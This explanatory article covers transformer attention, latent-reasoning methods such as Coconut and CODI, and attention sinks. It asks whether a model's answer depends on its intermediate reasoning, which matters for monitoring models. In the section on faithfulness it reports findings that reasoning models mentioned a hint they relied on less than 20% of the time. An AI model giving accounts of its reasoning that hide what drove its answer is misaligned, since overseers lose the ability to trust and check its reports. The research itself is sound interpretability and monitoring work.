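# Attention Sinks and Top-Attended Tokens as Evidence That a Language Model Uses Its Intermediate Reasoning

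## How does attention work, and what is an intermediate reasoning state?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. A transformer's central operation is attention, which lets the computation at one position in a text use information from earlier positions. Units called attention heads carry out this operation. Each head assigns an attention weight to every position available to it, and the weights sum to 1.

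Many models also produce intermediate steps between the question and the answer. Anyone who relies on those steps to check a legal argument or monitor a model for bad behaviour needs to know whether the answer depended on them, because a model could reach its answer by a shorter route and produce the steps anyway. Researchers can look up the attention weights to see whether the answer attends to the steps, but how much this tells them depends on what an attention weight is.

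### One attention head

The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the text. An attention head uses matrices learned in training to compute three shorter vectors from the vector at position $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The head then follows these steps.

1. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A high number means a good match.
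2. It divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. Vaswani and colleagues added this because they suspected that large dot products would leave almost no gradient to train on.
3. The causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that no position can draw on text to its right.
4. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of them all. The results are the attention weights, and masked positions get exactly 0.
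5. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds them up.
6. It multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the vector at the current position.

As a formula:

$$a_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

This example uses the three tokens "Tom is a" and one attention head computing its output for "a". The numbers below are invented. The keys have length 4 and the value vectors have length 2 (the original transformer used 64 for both).

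| Token | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (0.1, 0) | (0.084, 0) |
| is | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.457) |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (1, 1) | (0.042, 0.042) |

The weighted sum is (0.126, 0.499). "Tom" receives 84% of the attention, but most of the output comes from "is" because the value vector at "Tom" is so short. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, while value vectors determine what the head copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that which positions a head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves.

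Because the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier position holds useful information. In practice, a large share often goes to the first token regardless of its meaning. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

### From one head to a whole model

Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the layer adds all their outputs to the vector at the current position. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately and adds its own result. The next layer repeats these steps on the new vectors. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers have used for many of the experiments on hidden reasoning, has 12 layers of 12 heads. One answer position (a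 position at which the model predicts a token of its final answer) therefore has 144 sets of attention weights.

The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as the sum of the original token embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input) and everything the layers so far have added. They treat it as a communication channel, in which what one layer writes stays available for later layers to read unless some layer deletes it. This makes attention weights harder to interpret, because by the tenth layer the vector at "a" may hold a good deal about Tom, and a head that attends to "a" there may be reading that information as well as the word itself.

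Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions within a single pass, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stress in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. This is the best reason to take attention weights seriously.

### Written reasoning and two test tasks

An intermediate reasoning state is anything the model produces between the question and the answer that could hold partial results. The familiar kind is written reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which the model writes out steps in ordinary text and each token becomes part of the input for the next one.

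One problem in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, is a good example. John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches. Each cut costs $100. The task is to find how much he pays per year. The reference steps are 4−2=2, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3 and 3×100=300. A model has to calculate the 300 because the number is not in the question.

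ProsQA is a logic task that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built for *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Each question lists rules about made-up categories and then offers two options, as in "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?", so guessing gets half of the questions right. The solution is a chain in which Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. The other rules don't lead to the answer. On average, a problem contains 23 entities and categories with 36 links between them, and the shortest correct chain has 3.8 links.

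Unlike the other task, ProsQA includes the answer as one of two names in the question, so the model can copy a name at the answer position. The attention heads that do this would attend to the question even if the intermediate reasoning had determined which name to copy.

### Latent states

Writing a step down forces the model to pick one token at a time. Some newer methods skip this. They take the hidden vector that the model would have used to choose a token and feed it straight back in as the next input. Such a vector is a latent state. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the step compactly as

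$$e_{t+1}=g(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the last layer's vector at step $t$, $e_{t+1}$ is the next input, and $g$ either leaves the vector alone or applies a small learned transformation. The feedback itself carries information forward by one position, outside the attention mechanism.

Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, leaves the vector unchanged. One special token after the question switches the model into latent mode, and another switches it back to text. Training starts from ordinary written reasoning and removes it in stages. At stage $k$, latent states replace the first $k$ written steps, with two states per step on GSM8K and one per step on ProsQA. By the end, the model reasons with six latent states and no text on both tasks. The training loss (the error that training reduces) counts only the remaining text, so a latent state has to help the model predict what comes later but need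 not encode the step it replaced.

With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut reached 34.1% on GSM8K, against 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for a model that Hao and colleagues trained to answer directly. On ProsQA it reached 97.0%, against 77.5% for written reasoning. However, a variant that went through the same training stages without latent states scored 95.5% on ProsQA and only 21.6% on GSM8K. Most of the gain on ProsQA therefore seems to come from the training schedule, which is a reason to doubt that the latent states contribute much there.

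*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains the model in a single stage, with the same network acting as teacher and student. The teacher learns to produce written steps and an answer, while the student learns to produce six latent states and then the answer. A two-layer network transforms each latent state before the model receives it as input. Besides the usual loss on the text, training penalises the absolute difference between the student's and teacher's hidden vectors in every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". The gradient from this penalty flows only through the student's vectors.

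That colon is the answer position, where the model predicts the first token of the answer. CODI therefore trains the activations at this position to resemble those that follow written steps, but it doesn't specify what the latent states should contain. Shen and colleagues removed the final step from the teacher's reasoning so that the teacher couldn't copy the result from it. The full method reached 43.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning. Accuracy fell to 31.7% when the final step was kept, and to 24.5% when the matching penalty was removed instead.

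Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compare several such methods in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* and class both Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised. Neither training objective directly penalises a model for bypassing the latent states on the way from question to answer.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model works on the grass problem, writes "12/4=3" and goes on to answer 300. Someone who says that it "used" this step could mean any of the following:

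1. The answer position attends to the state. Some head puts a large attention weight on the "3" when the model predicts "300".
2. Information can be decoded from the state. A researcher can recover the number of cuts per year from the hidden vector at that position.
3. The answer depends on the state. Change the 3 to a 5, and the answer moves, perhaps to 500. This is causal use.
4. The state records the model's real reasoning. The model got to 300 by dividing 12 months by 4, and the text leaves out nothing that mattered.

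Researchers usually test decoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden vectors. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives the standard warning that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. For example, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 74% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image models that count objects. At some middle-layer positions, a probe recovered little about the count, yet swapping the vectors there changed the model's prediction.

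The usual shortcut for reading a latent state is to convert the vector into its nearest vocabulary tokens. Shen and colleagues did this for problems that CODI had solved, and the decoded intermediate results matched the reference solution in 97.1% of one-step problems and 75.0% of three-step problems. CODI may be calculating these results in its hidden vectors. However, Aswal and colleagues ran a similar check on a control model that had fixed learned tokens in place of the latent states, so no hidden vector was ever fed back, and they found correct intermediate results even more often than in CODI. Decoding correct intermediate results is therefore weak evidence that feeding back latent states produces the answer.

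Showing that a model causally uses its reasoning requires comparing runs. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one direct. The reasoning counts as necessary if perturbing it changes the answer. Both paths can be active at once, and Aswal and colleagues argue for treating the influence of latent states as a matter of degree rather than all-or-nothing.

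The claim about real reasoning is the most demanding. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Written reasoning can influence the answer without meeting this definition. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models relying on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Levy and colleagues have proposed that written reasoning is better understood as computational state outside the model than as a message to a reader. On that view, a step can strongly affect the answer without explaining it.

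If no later position attends to a state in any layer, and the model does not feed the state forward as an input, the state cannot affect the answer. Attention weights alone establish little else about whether the answer depends on the state. A state that receives a small weight can still have a large effect if its value vector is long, and a state can affect the answer indirectly if a position in between passes its content on.

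### Three ways to intervene

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the answer changes. One method, ablation, removes the state or overwrites it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists the common replacements: zeros, an average over many inputs, the vector from a noisy input, or the vector from a different example. Zeros and noise can put the model in conditions that never occur in normal use.

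Attention knockout leaves the state in place and blocks one position from attending to it. Geva and colleagues, who introduced the method, set the attention scores for the blocked connection to minus infinity before the softmax, for all heads in consecutive layers. In prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking the last position from attending to the subject's tokens (here, "Beats Music") cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out that the softmax then redistributes the blocked weight to the other positions. In the "Tom is a" example, blocking "Tom" raises the weight on "is" from 0.114 to 0.731, and the output changes from (0.126, 0.499) to (0.269, 3.193).

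Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another to see whether the second run's output changes to match the first. A researcher might take the latent states from a problem whose answer is 300, insert them while the model works on a problem whose answer is 18, and check which number the model outputs.

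## What have researchers concluded from the tokens an answer attends to most?

A top-k list ranks the k earlier tokens with the highest attention weights at a given position. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such lists, citing one as evidence that latent states carry out arithmetic and another as evidence that a model answers without using its latent states. Each conclusion is based on a handful of worked examples at most, so its reliability depends largely on whether interventions on the same model support it.

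### What CODI's latent states attend to

Shen and colleagues published an early list of this kind to support their claim that CODI's latent states hold readable intermediate results. For one arithmetic problem, they show the ten tokens that each of the six latent states attends to most and the five vocabulary tokens it decodes to. One latent state attends to "1" and "7" and decodes to "7", which fits multiplying 1 by 7. The operator isn't among the attended tokens, and Shen and colleagues infer that the layers perform the operation implicitly. They also noticed a seemingly meaningless state between one intermediate result and the next, and guessed that such states are placeholders or transitional steps.

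This list covers positions where the model is still reasoning, so it can't show whether the answer position attends to the latent states. The paper also omits how it combines the attention weights from GPT-2 small's 144 heads into one number per token. The rule is a plain average over all layers and heads, and a reimplementation with that average reproduces the pattern. Odd-numbered latent states decode to intermediate results and attend to the numbers that go into one operation, while even-numbered states decode to apparently random characters and attend most to the state before them. When a number comes from the question, the latent state sometimes attends to an unrelated token just after it. The vector at that token may already hold the number, but a list of words can't show whether it does.

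Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Scratchpad Thinking*, found the same alternation in CODI and tested it with interventions. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at even-numbered states, which they describe as storage. When they forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after odd-numbered states, where they think the computation happens. Both results fit the attention pattern. However, Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation in control models without CODI's training, so the pattern may have little to do with learning to reason in latent states.

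### The ten tokens behind Coconut's answers

Cui and colleagues examined which tokens the answer attends to most in a ProsQA example that asks whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. Eva is a zumpus, every zumpus is a jompus, every jompus is a terpus and every terpus is a gerpus, so the answer is gerpus. Coconut produces this word as three tokens, "ger", "p" and "us". For each one, Cui and colleagues marked the ten tokens with the highest attention scores, leaving out the top one because it consistently acted as an attention sink. All the marked tokens were in the question, so the researchers concluded that the prediction in this example relies mainly on the question and not on the latent states.

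In their GSM8K example, by contrast, most of the ten top-attended tokens are latent tokens when Coconut predicts the answer, 18. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day.

The two lists are limited evidence that the model bypasses its latent states on one task and uses them on the other, because Cui and colleagues give only one example per task and don't say which layer or heads the scores come from or how they averaged them. Those choices can change which tokens rank highest. Some of the marked tokens in the ProsQA example come from sentences about Max and Tom, which have no bearing on Eva, so appearing on the list is poor evidence that a token helped determine the answer.

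Chance also partly explains the ProsQA list. The question has roughly 150 tokens if every made-up word splits into three, as "gerpus" does. There are only six latent states, so ten tokens picked at random would usually miss all of them. The answer is also a name in the question, so heads that copy it would attend to that name anyway. The GSM8K list is harder to explain by chance because latent tokens dominate it despite being a small part of the context.

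### Answering with no latent states

Cui and colleagues had better evidence than the lists. They tested four methods on two base models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. Two of the methods were Coconut and CODI. The other two supervise the latent states more strongly:

- SIM-CoT adds a decoder during training that has to reconstruct a written step from each latent state.
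- CoLaR averages the vectors of several consecutive reasoning tokens (five in these experiments) and trains the latent states to match the averages.

The first test varied the number of latent states at inference. On ProsQA, the accuracy of Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT hardly changed, even with no latent states. CoLaR's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with the number of latent states. Without any, CoLaR's accuracy dropped to nearly zero, but CODI with Llama still solved about 30% of problems. Shen and colleagues measured 30.9% for the same base model trained to answer directly, so CODI seems to answer directly about as well as that model. With latent states, CODI solves 55.6%, about 25 percentage points more.

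This test shows that a model can answer without latent states, but it could still use them when they are present. Testing whether it does means leaving the states in place and corrupting them.

### Answering with noisy latent states

In the second test, Cui and colleagues let the model finish its latent reasoning, added random noise to the latent embedding, and then had the model write its answer. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, so the noise vector had a length of about $100\sqrt{768}\approx 2{,}770$, more than 100 times the latent embeddings' average length of 24.42. For comparison, Cui and colleagues added the same noise to the last token of written reasoning before the answer.

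| Base model | Method | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 34.1% | 3.8% | 97.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 43.6% | 8.9% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-2 | SIM-CoT | 42.2% | 7.1% | 80.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-2 | CoLaR | 18.4% | 2.8% | 77.5% | 46.8% |
| GPT-2 | Written reasoning | 43.6% | 0.1% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama | Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
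| Llama | CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama | SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama | CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama | Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

For Coconut, these results broadly match the attention lists. Noise lowers its accuracy little or not at all on ProsQA, where the list contained only question tokens, and a great deal on GSM8K, where latent tokens dominated. But the size of the GSM8K effect depends heavily on the base model, which a list from a single example could not have shown. Coconut loses nearly all its accuracy with GPT-2 but keeps more than half with Llama.

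Cui and colleagues infer from the collapse of written reasoning under noise that it depends on its steps much more than latent reasoning does. The ProsQA figures make this comparison doubtful. A model that had lost its reasoning but could still pick one of the two names would get about half the questions right. Written reasoning scored 0.0% and 0.4%, so the noise probably stopped the model from producing a sensible answer. Something similar may have happened to Coconut on GSM8K, where it scored 3.8% with GPT-2 under noise, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a model trained to answer directly. Noise this large does more damage than just removing the contents of the latent states would.

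It is also unclear how many latent states the noise reached. Cui and colleagues write that they injected it into "the embedding corresponding to the latent token", in the singular, after latent reasoning had ended. By then a model has normally cached the key and value vectors for all six latent positions, and the answer position attends to that cache. Noise in the last embedding alone would therefore leave the other five latent states intact. If the model instead recomputed the cache from six noisy embeddings, the ProsQA result would be much stronger evidence that the model bypasses its latent reasoning.

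The paper also reports two different accuracies for what appears to be the same condition, Coconut on ProsQA with noise. The main results give 89.0% and an appendix gives 97.8%, while both give 97.8% without noise. Coconut withstands the noise on either figure, but its accuracy drops 8.8 points in the main results and not at all in the appendix.

An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that perturbing Coconut's latent states had little effect on its answers. They describe the states as placeholders and suggest that training encourages the model to learn shortcuts that predict the answer without step-by-step reasoning.

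### Training Coconut to depend on its latent states

If training causes the shortcut, different training should remove it. Cui and colleagues had noticed that Coconut often jumped straight to an answer when they gave it fewer latent states than usual, although the original training should have taught it to write out the remaining steps. They suspected that the later stages of training had overwritten what the model learned in the earlier ones, so they made two changes to the training.

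The first change is to reuse data from earlier stages. At stage $k$, the share of training examples from each stage $i\le k$ is proportional to $i+1$. At stage 2, the model therefore trains on examples from stages 0, 1 and 2 in the ratio 1:2:3. On GSM8K, this change alone raised the accuracy of Coconut with GPT-2 from 34.1% to 41.1%.

The second change limits the loss in early stages to the next reasoning step after the latent states. Coconut's usual loss includes the final answer, so every stage trains the model to go from the question to the answer.

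With both changes, accuracy on ProsQA was 93.6% without noise and 4.4% with it. Neither change removed the shortcut by itself. Reusing earlier data gave 97.4% without noise and 94.8% with it, and the new loss gave 93.6% and 93.8%. Removing the shortcut therefore lowered accuracy without noise by about four points.

This experiment serves as a control for the noise test. The same kind of noise on the same task can ruin Coconut's answers, so the noise isn't too weak to matter. The retrained model could still rely on a latent state that the noise reaches, while the original model relies on others that it misses. But the original model does equally well on ProsQA with no latent states at all, so it is much more likely that it bypasses them. The conclusion that Cui and colleagues drew from their ProsQA list is probably right, and the main evidence for it is the test with no latent states.

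The retrained model would also be a good test of attention lists, because its answers depend on the latent states but are still names from the question. If its ten most-attended tokens were still all in the question, the original list could not count as evidence that the original model bypasses its latent states.

### Measuring attention across a whole test set

A top-ten list of tokens omits the size of the attention weights, and a single example may be unusual. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by measuring attention weights on every problem in the GSM8K test set. Its method, also called MUX, trains each latent state to predict a weighted mixture of the tokens in one chunk of the written reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether answers attend more to these latent states than to CODI's.

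They used Llama 3.2 1B and took the attention weights in the last layer at five positions leading into the answer. These are the marker that ends latent reasoning, "The", "answer", "is" and the colon. At each position they added up the weights on the latent states to get the attention mass. They then divided it by the latent states' share of the context to get the attention lift:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{attention mass on the latent states}}{K/N}$$

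Here $K$ is the number of latent states and $N$ is the number of preceding tokens. If six of 66 tokens are latent states, they make up 9% of the context, so an attention mass of 9% gives a lift of 1, the value for uniform attention.

| Positions | Lift, MUX | Lift, CODI | Problems where MUX gives latent states more attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.633 | 0.542 | 85.1% |
| Colon only | 0.544 | 0.295 | 91.8% |

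Suleymanzade and colleagues conclude that MUX uses its latent states more effectively than CODI does. They also show an attention map for one problem, where they say CODI's attention largely bypasses the latent states.

MUX gave its latent states more attention than CODI did on most problems, which supports a difference between the two models. It is harder to say whether either model attends to its latent states a lot or a little. Every lift in the table is below 1, so even MUX gives its latent states less attention than uniform weights would. However, Suleymanzade and colleagues don't mention excluding the attention sink, and a large sink lowers the lift of everything else. If the sink took 60% of the weight in both models, excluding it would raise the lift at the colon to about 1.3 for MUX and 0.7 for CODI, putting MUX above the uniform level and CODI below it.

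The inference from attention to use is even weaker. At the colon, the lift for MUX is nearly twice that for CODI, but the two models have almost the same accuracy on GSM8K, at 56.7% and 55.6%. Cui and colleagues tested CODI with the same base model on the same task, and adding noise to the latent embedding cut its accuracy from 55.6% to 27.5%. A model can therefore have a lift of 0.295 in the last layer and still lose about half its correct answers when noise corrupts its latent states. Earlier layers might attend to those states more, which measuring only the last layer would not show.

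Suleymanzade and colleagues also prove a result that explains why CODI's training leaves the attention mass open. The proof treats the hidden vector at the colon as a weighted sum of value vectors, and the target is the vector that written reasoning produces there. Suppose that some mixture of the value vectors outside the latent states already comes within a distance $\varepsilon_0$ of the target. Now give the latent states a total weight of $\eta$ and scale the rest down to $1-\eta$. The new distance from the target is at most

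$$\varepsilon_0+C\eta$$

where $C$ depends only on the lengths of the vectors involved. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the attention mass on the latent states vanishes while the match stays about as good as before. The training penalty therefore can't guarantee any minimum amount of attention to the latent states.

This shows that CODI's training lets the model bypass the latent states if the other positions can supply the target by themselves. Those positions include the words "The answer is", which come after the latent states and may already contain information from them. If so, the model could depend on the latent states indirectly even when attention to them at the colon is low.

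The corresponding guarantee for MUX is also conditional. Its lower bound on the attention mass is useful only if the answer position would already attend more to the intended content of the latent states than to the rest of the context.

### When an answer needs both the question and the latent states

Attention to the question need not come at the expense of the latent states. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model with three layers of two heads on a task where the answer needs both. The model receives three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and computes

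$$s_2=x_1x_2+1,\qquad s_3=s_2x_3+1$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16, the remainder of 66.

Several heads at the answer position attend strongly to $x_3$, the last number in the question. By the reasoning applied to the ProsQA list, this would point to a bypass. Liang and Pan then used attention knockout to stop the answer position from attending to the six latent states and the two markers around them. Accuracy fell to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from random guessing among 50 numbers. When they left just one of these positions open, any of the first four latent states restored most of the accuracy, but neither marker did.

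Probes and activation patching suggest that the intermediate result $s_2$ forms at the opening marker and in the early latent states, while $x_3$ reaches the answer position almost directly. Copying the latent states from a correct run into a run with the wrong $x_3$ never corrected the answer, but copying the vector at the answer position after the second layer always did. The heads that attend to $x_3$ retrieve a number the model needs, which the model then multiplies by a result it computed in its latent states.

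## Why does the first token receive so much attention?

Cui and colleagues left the attention sink off their top-ten lists. In most models the sink is the first token of the text, and it would top the list whatever the question was about. Researchers now understand fairly well how a model produces a sink, but they agree less about what it does, and so about whether attention to it ever passes on information about the text.

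### A cache that failed without its first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon while looking for a way to run chatbots indefinitely on limited memory. A model normally stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token. To save memory, they had Llama-2-13B store only those of the latest 1,024 tokens as it processed a book of 65,000 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, it fell to 5.40.

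The opening words of a book should be of little use tens of thousands of tokens later. To check this, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity rose only to 5.60. The model's performance therefore depended on having some tokens at those positions, but hardly on which tokens they were.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" traces this to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for this surplus because every position can attend to it, while a token in the middle of the text is visible only from that point on. Deleting the first token removes a large part of the softmax's denominator, so the weights on all the remaining tokens jump.

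A modest lead in the scores is enough to produce a sink, which works as a default that a good enough match can override. Suppose a head can attend to 100 positions and scores the first token 5 points above each of the other 99. Since $e^5\approx 148$, the first token gets $148/(148+99)$, or 60% of the weight. If one of the other tokens now scores 3 points above the first, that token gets 92% and the first token's share drops to about 5%.

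### How common sinks are

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual measure, the sink rate. For each head, they average the weight that all $T$ positions give to the first token, and they count the head as having a sink if the average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, normally 0.3:

$$\text{sink rate}=\text{share of heads with}\ \ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{i,1}>\varepsilon$$

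They used texts of 64 tokens, for which uniform attention would give an average of only 0.07.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Attention sinks appear even when the input is random tokens, which have no meaning to attend to. They also remain after further training. The sink rate is 92.9% in the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 88.3% in the chat version of Mistral-7B.

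*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied a much stricter threshold of 0.8 to the Llama 3.1 family. The rate was 46.0% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 73.5% for 70 billion and 78.3% for 405 billion. The first token therefore receives at least about 63% of attention in the largest model, averaged over heads.

The models in latent-reasoning studies are smaller, but they also attend heavily to the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that in GPT-2 small, the first position gets 56% of the attention from later tokens, averaged over the heads in layers 4 to 11. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a sink rate of 98.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, the next size up from the 1B model that Cui and colleagues tested.

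### What sets the first position apart

The first token can attend only to itself because of the causal mask. Its attention weight on itself is therefore 1 in every head, and each head's output there is the token's own value vector times the output matrix. At later positions, a head normally mixes value vectors from several tokens. Later layers could use this difference to recognise the first position.

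Kiya and colleagues tested whether a token receives so much attention because it can attend only to itself. They forced position 16 in ordinary text to attend only to itself in every layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sink rate at that position rose from 0.1% to 74.2%. It rose from under 1% to between 47% and 84% in three other models, but only from 3.7% to 15.1% in Mistral-7B. By contrast, giving the first token's key the position code of a randomly chosen later token did not substantially lower the sink rate in any of the five models.

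They suspected that a token becomes a sink because its attention output doesn't mix different value vectors, and that attending only to itself is just the usual cause. They could separate the two with a text that repeats one token, because a head can spread its weight over many positions and still copy the same value vector from each. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position in such a text developed the internal signature of a sink. When they inserted one different token, the signature appeared only at positions before it. This result was consistent in three of the five models. It also explains the zeros in the last column of the table above, because no position stands out when every position looks like a first token. GPT-2 is different because it adds a distinct learned vector at each position, so repeated tokens have different representations.

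Many models also begin every text with a special start token, which can itself become a sink. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the start token with the token at position 16, the sink moved with it in all three models that use one. The ordinary token now in first place still had a sink rate of about 90% in the two Llama models, but only 17% in Mistral-7B. Training practice probably accounts for this difference. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the start token always in first place, and removing it after training cut the sink rate from 90.8% to 0.05% and ruined the models' predictions. Models trained without a start token used whatever token came first as the sink.

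### Large activations, aligned keys and short values

The signature Kiya and colleagues looked for is a massive activation, a single entry in a token's hidden vector that is far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an entry as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. It appears suddenly in the output of layer 2, always in the same coordinate, and stays nearly constant until layer 30.

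*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this jump to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block, at a location fixed for a given model. When the coordinate's value is extreme enough, the block's output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix, which already have the shape of a massive activation.

The activation affects attention through layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden vector before the model computes queries, keys and values. One or two entries in the first token's vector are so large that rescaling shrinks all the others towards zero. The first token therefore enters each middle layer as almost the same sparse vector whatever word it is, and the layer computes almost the same key and value from it every time.

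In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys, which by itself would lower its attention scores. But the key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, and this alignment more than makes up for its length. The first token's value vector is also much shorter than other tokens', so a head that puts most of its weight there copies very little.

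### The circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out the sink in GPT-2 small in more detail. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query and key. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{i,j}=(x_iW_q)(x_jW_k)^\top+(x_iW_q)b_K^\top+b_Q(x_jW_k)^\top+b_Qb_K^\top$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the hidden vectors, $W_q$ and $W_k$ the query and key matrices, and $b_Q$ and $b_K$ the biases. The terms containing $b_K$ are the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels them. The remaining bias term, $b_Q(x_jW_k)^\top$, doesn't depend on $i$. If it is large for some position, every later position attends to that one more, whatever its own query contains.

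This term is very large for position 1. GPT-2 marks each position by adding a learned vector to the token's embedding, and the feed-forward block in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations in three of the 768 coordinates. The query bias, multiplied by the key matrix, is also largest in these three coordinates.

To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one component at a time on 300 samples of prose, GSM8K problems and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of each text placed on position 1. Uniform attention would give 0.034.

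| Change | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position signals instead | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip every feed-forward block | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
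| Zero the three matching columns of the key matrix | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns instead | 0.563 |

Replacing the position vector at position 1 removes the sink completely, while erasing the word there barely changes the sink. So when the first word of a ProsQA question is among a GPT-2 model's top-attended tokens, the reason is most likely its position, not the word itself. The three-part account is incomplete, since the sink keeps 45% of its strength without the query biases and 65% without the key columns.

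The table also limits how far the results of Kiya and colleagues extend. When position 1 in GPT-2 has the wrong position vector, it still attends only to itself but the sink disappears, so attending only to itself isn't enough to create a sink in this model. All five models that Kiya and colleagues tested lack learned position vectors and instead encode position by rotating queries and keys.

No part of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary for sinks in general. Many models have no query biases, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in others without any position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training builds a sink from whatever components the model has, which suggests that sinks are useful to the model.

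### When sinks appear in training

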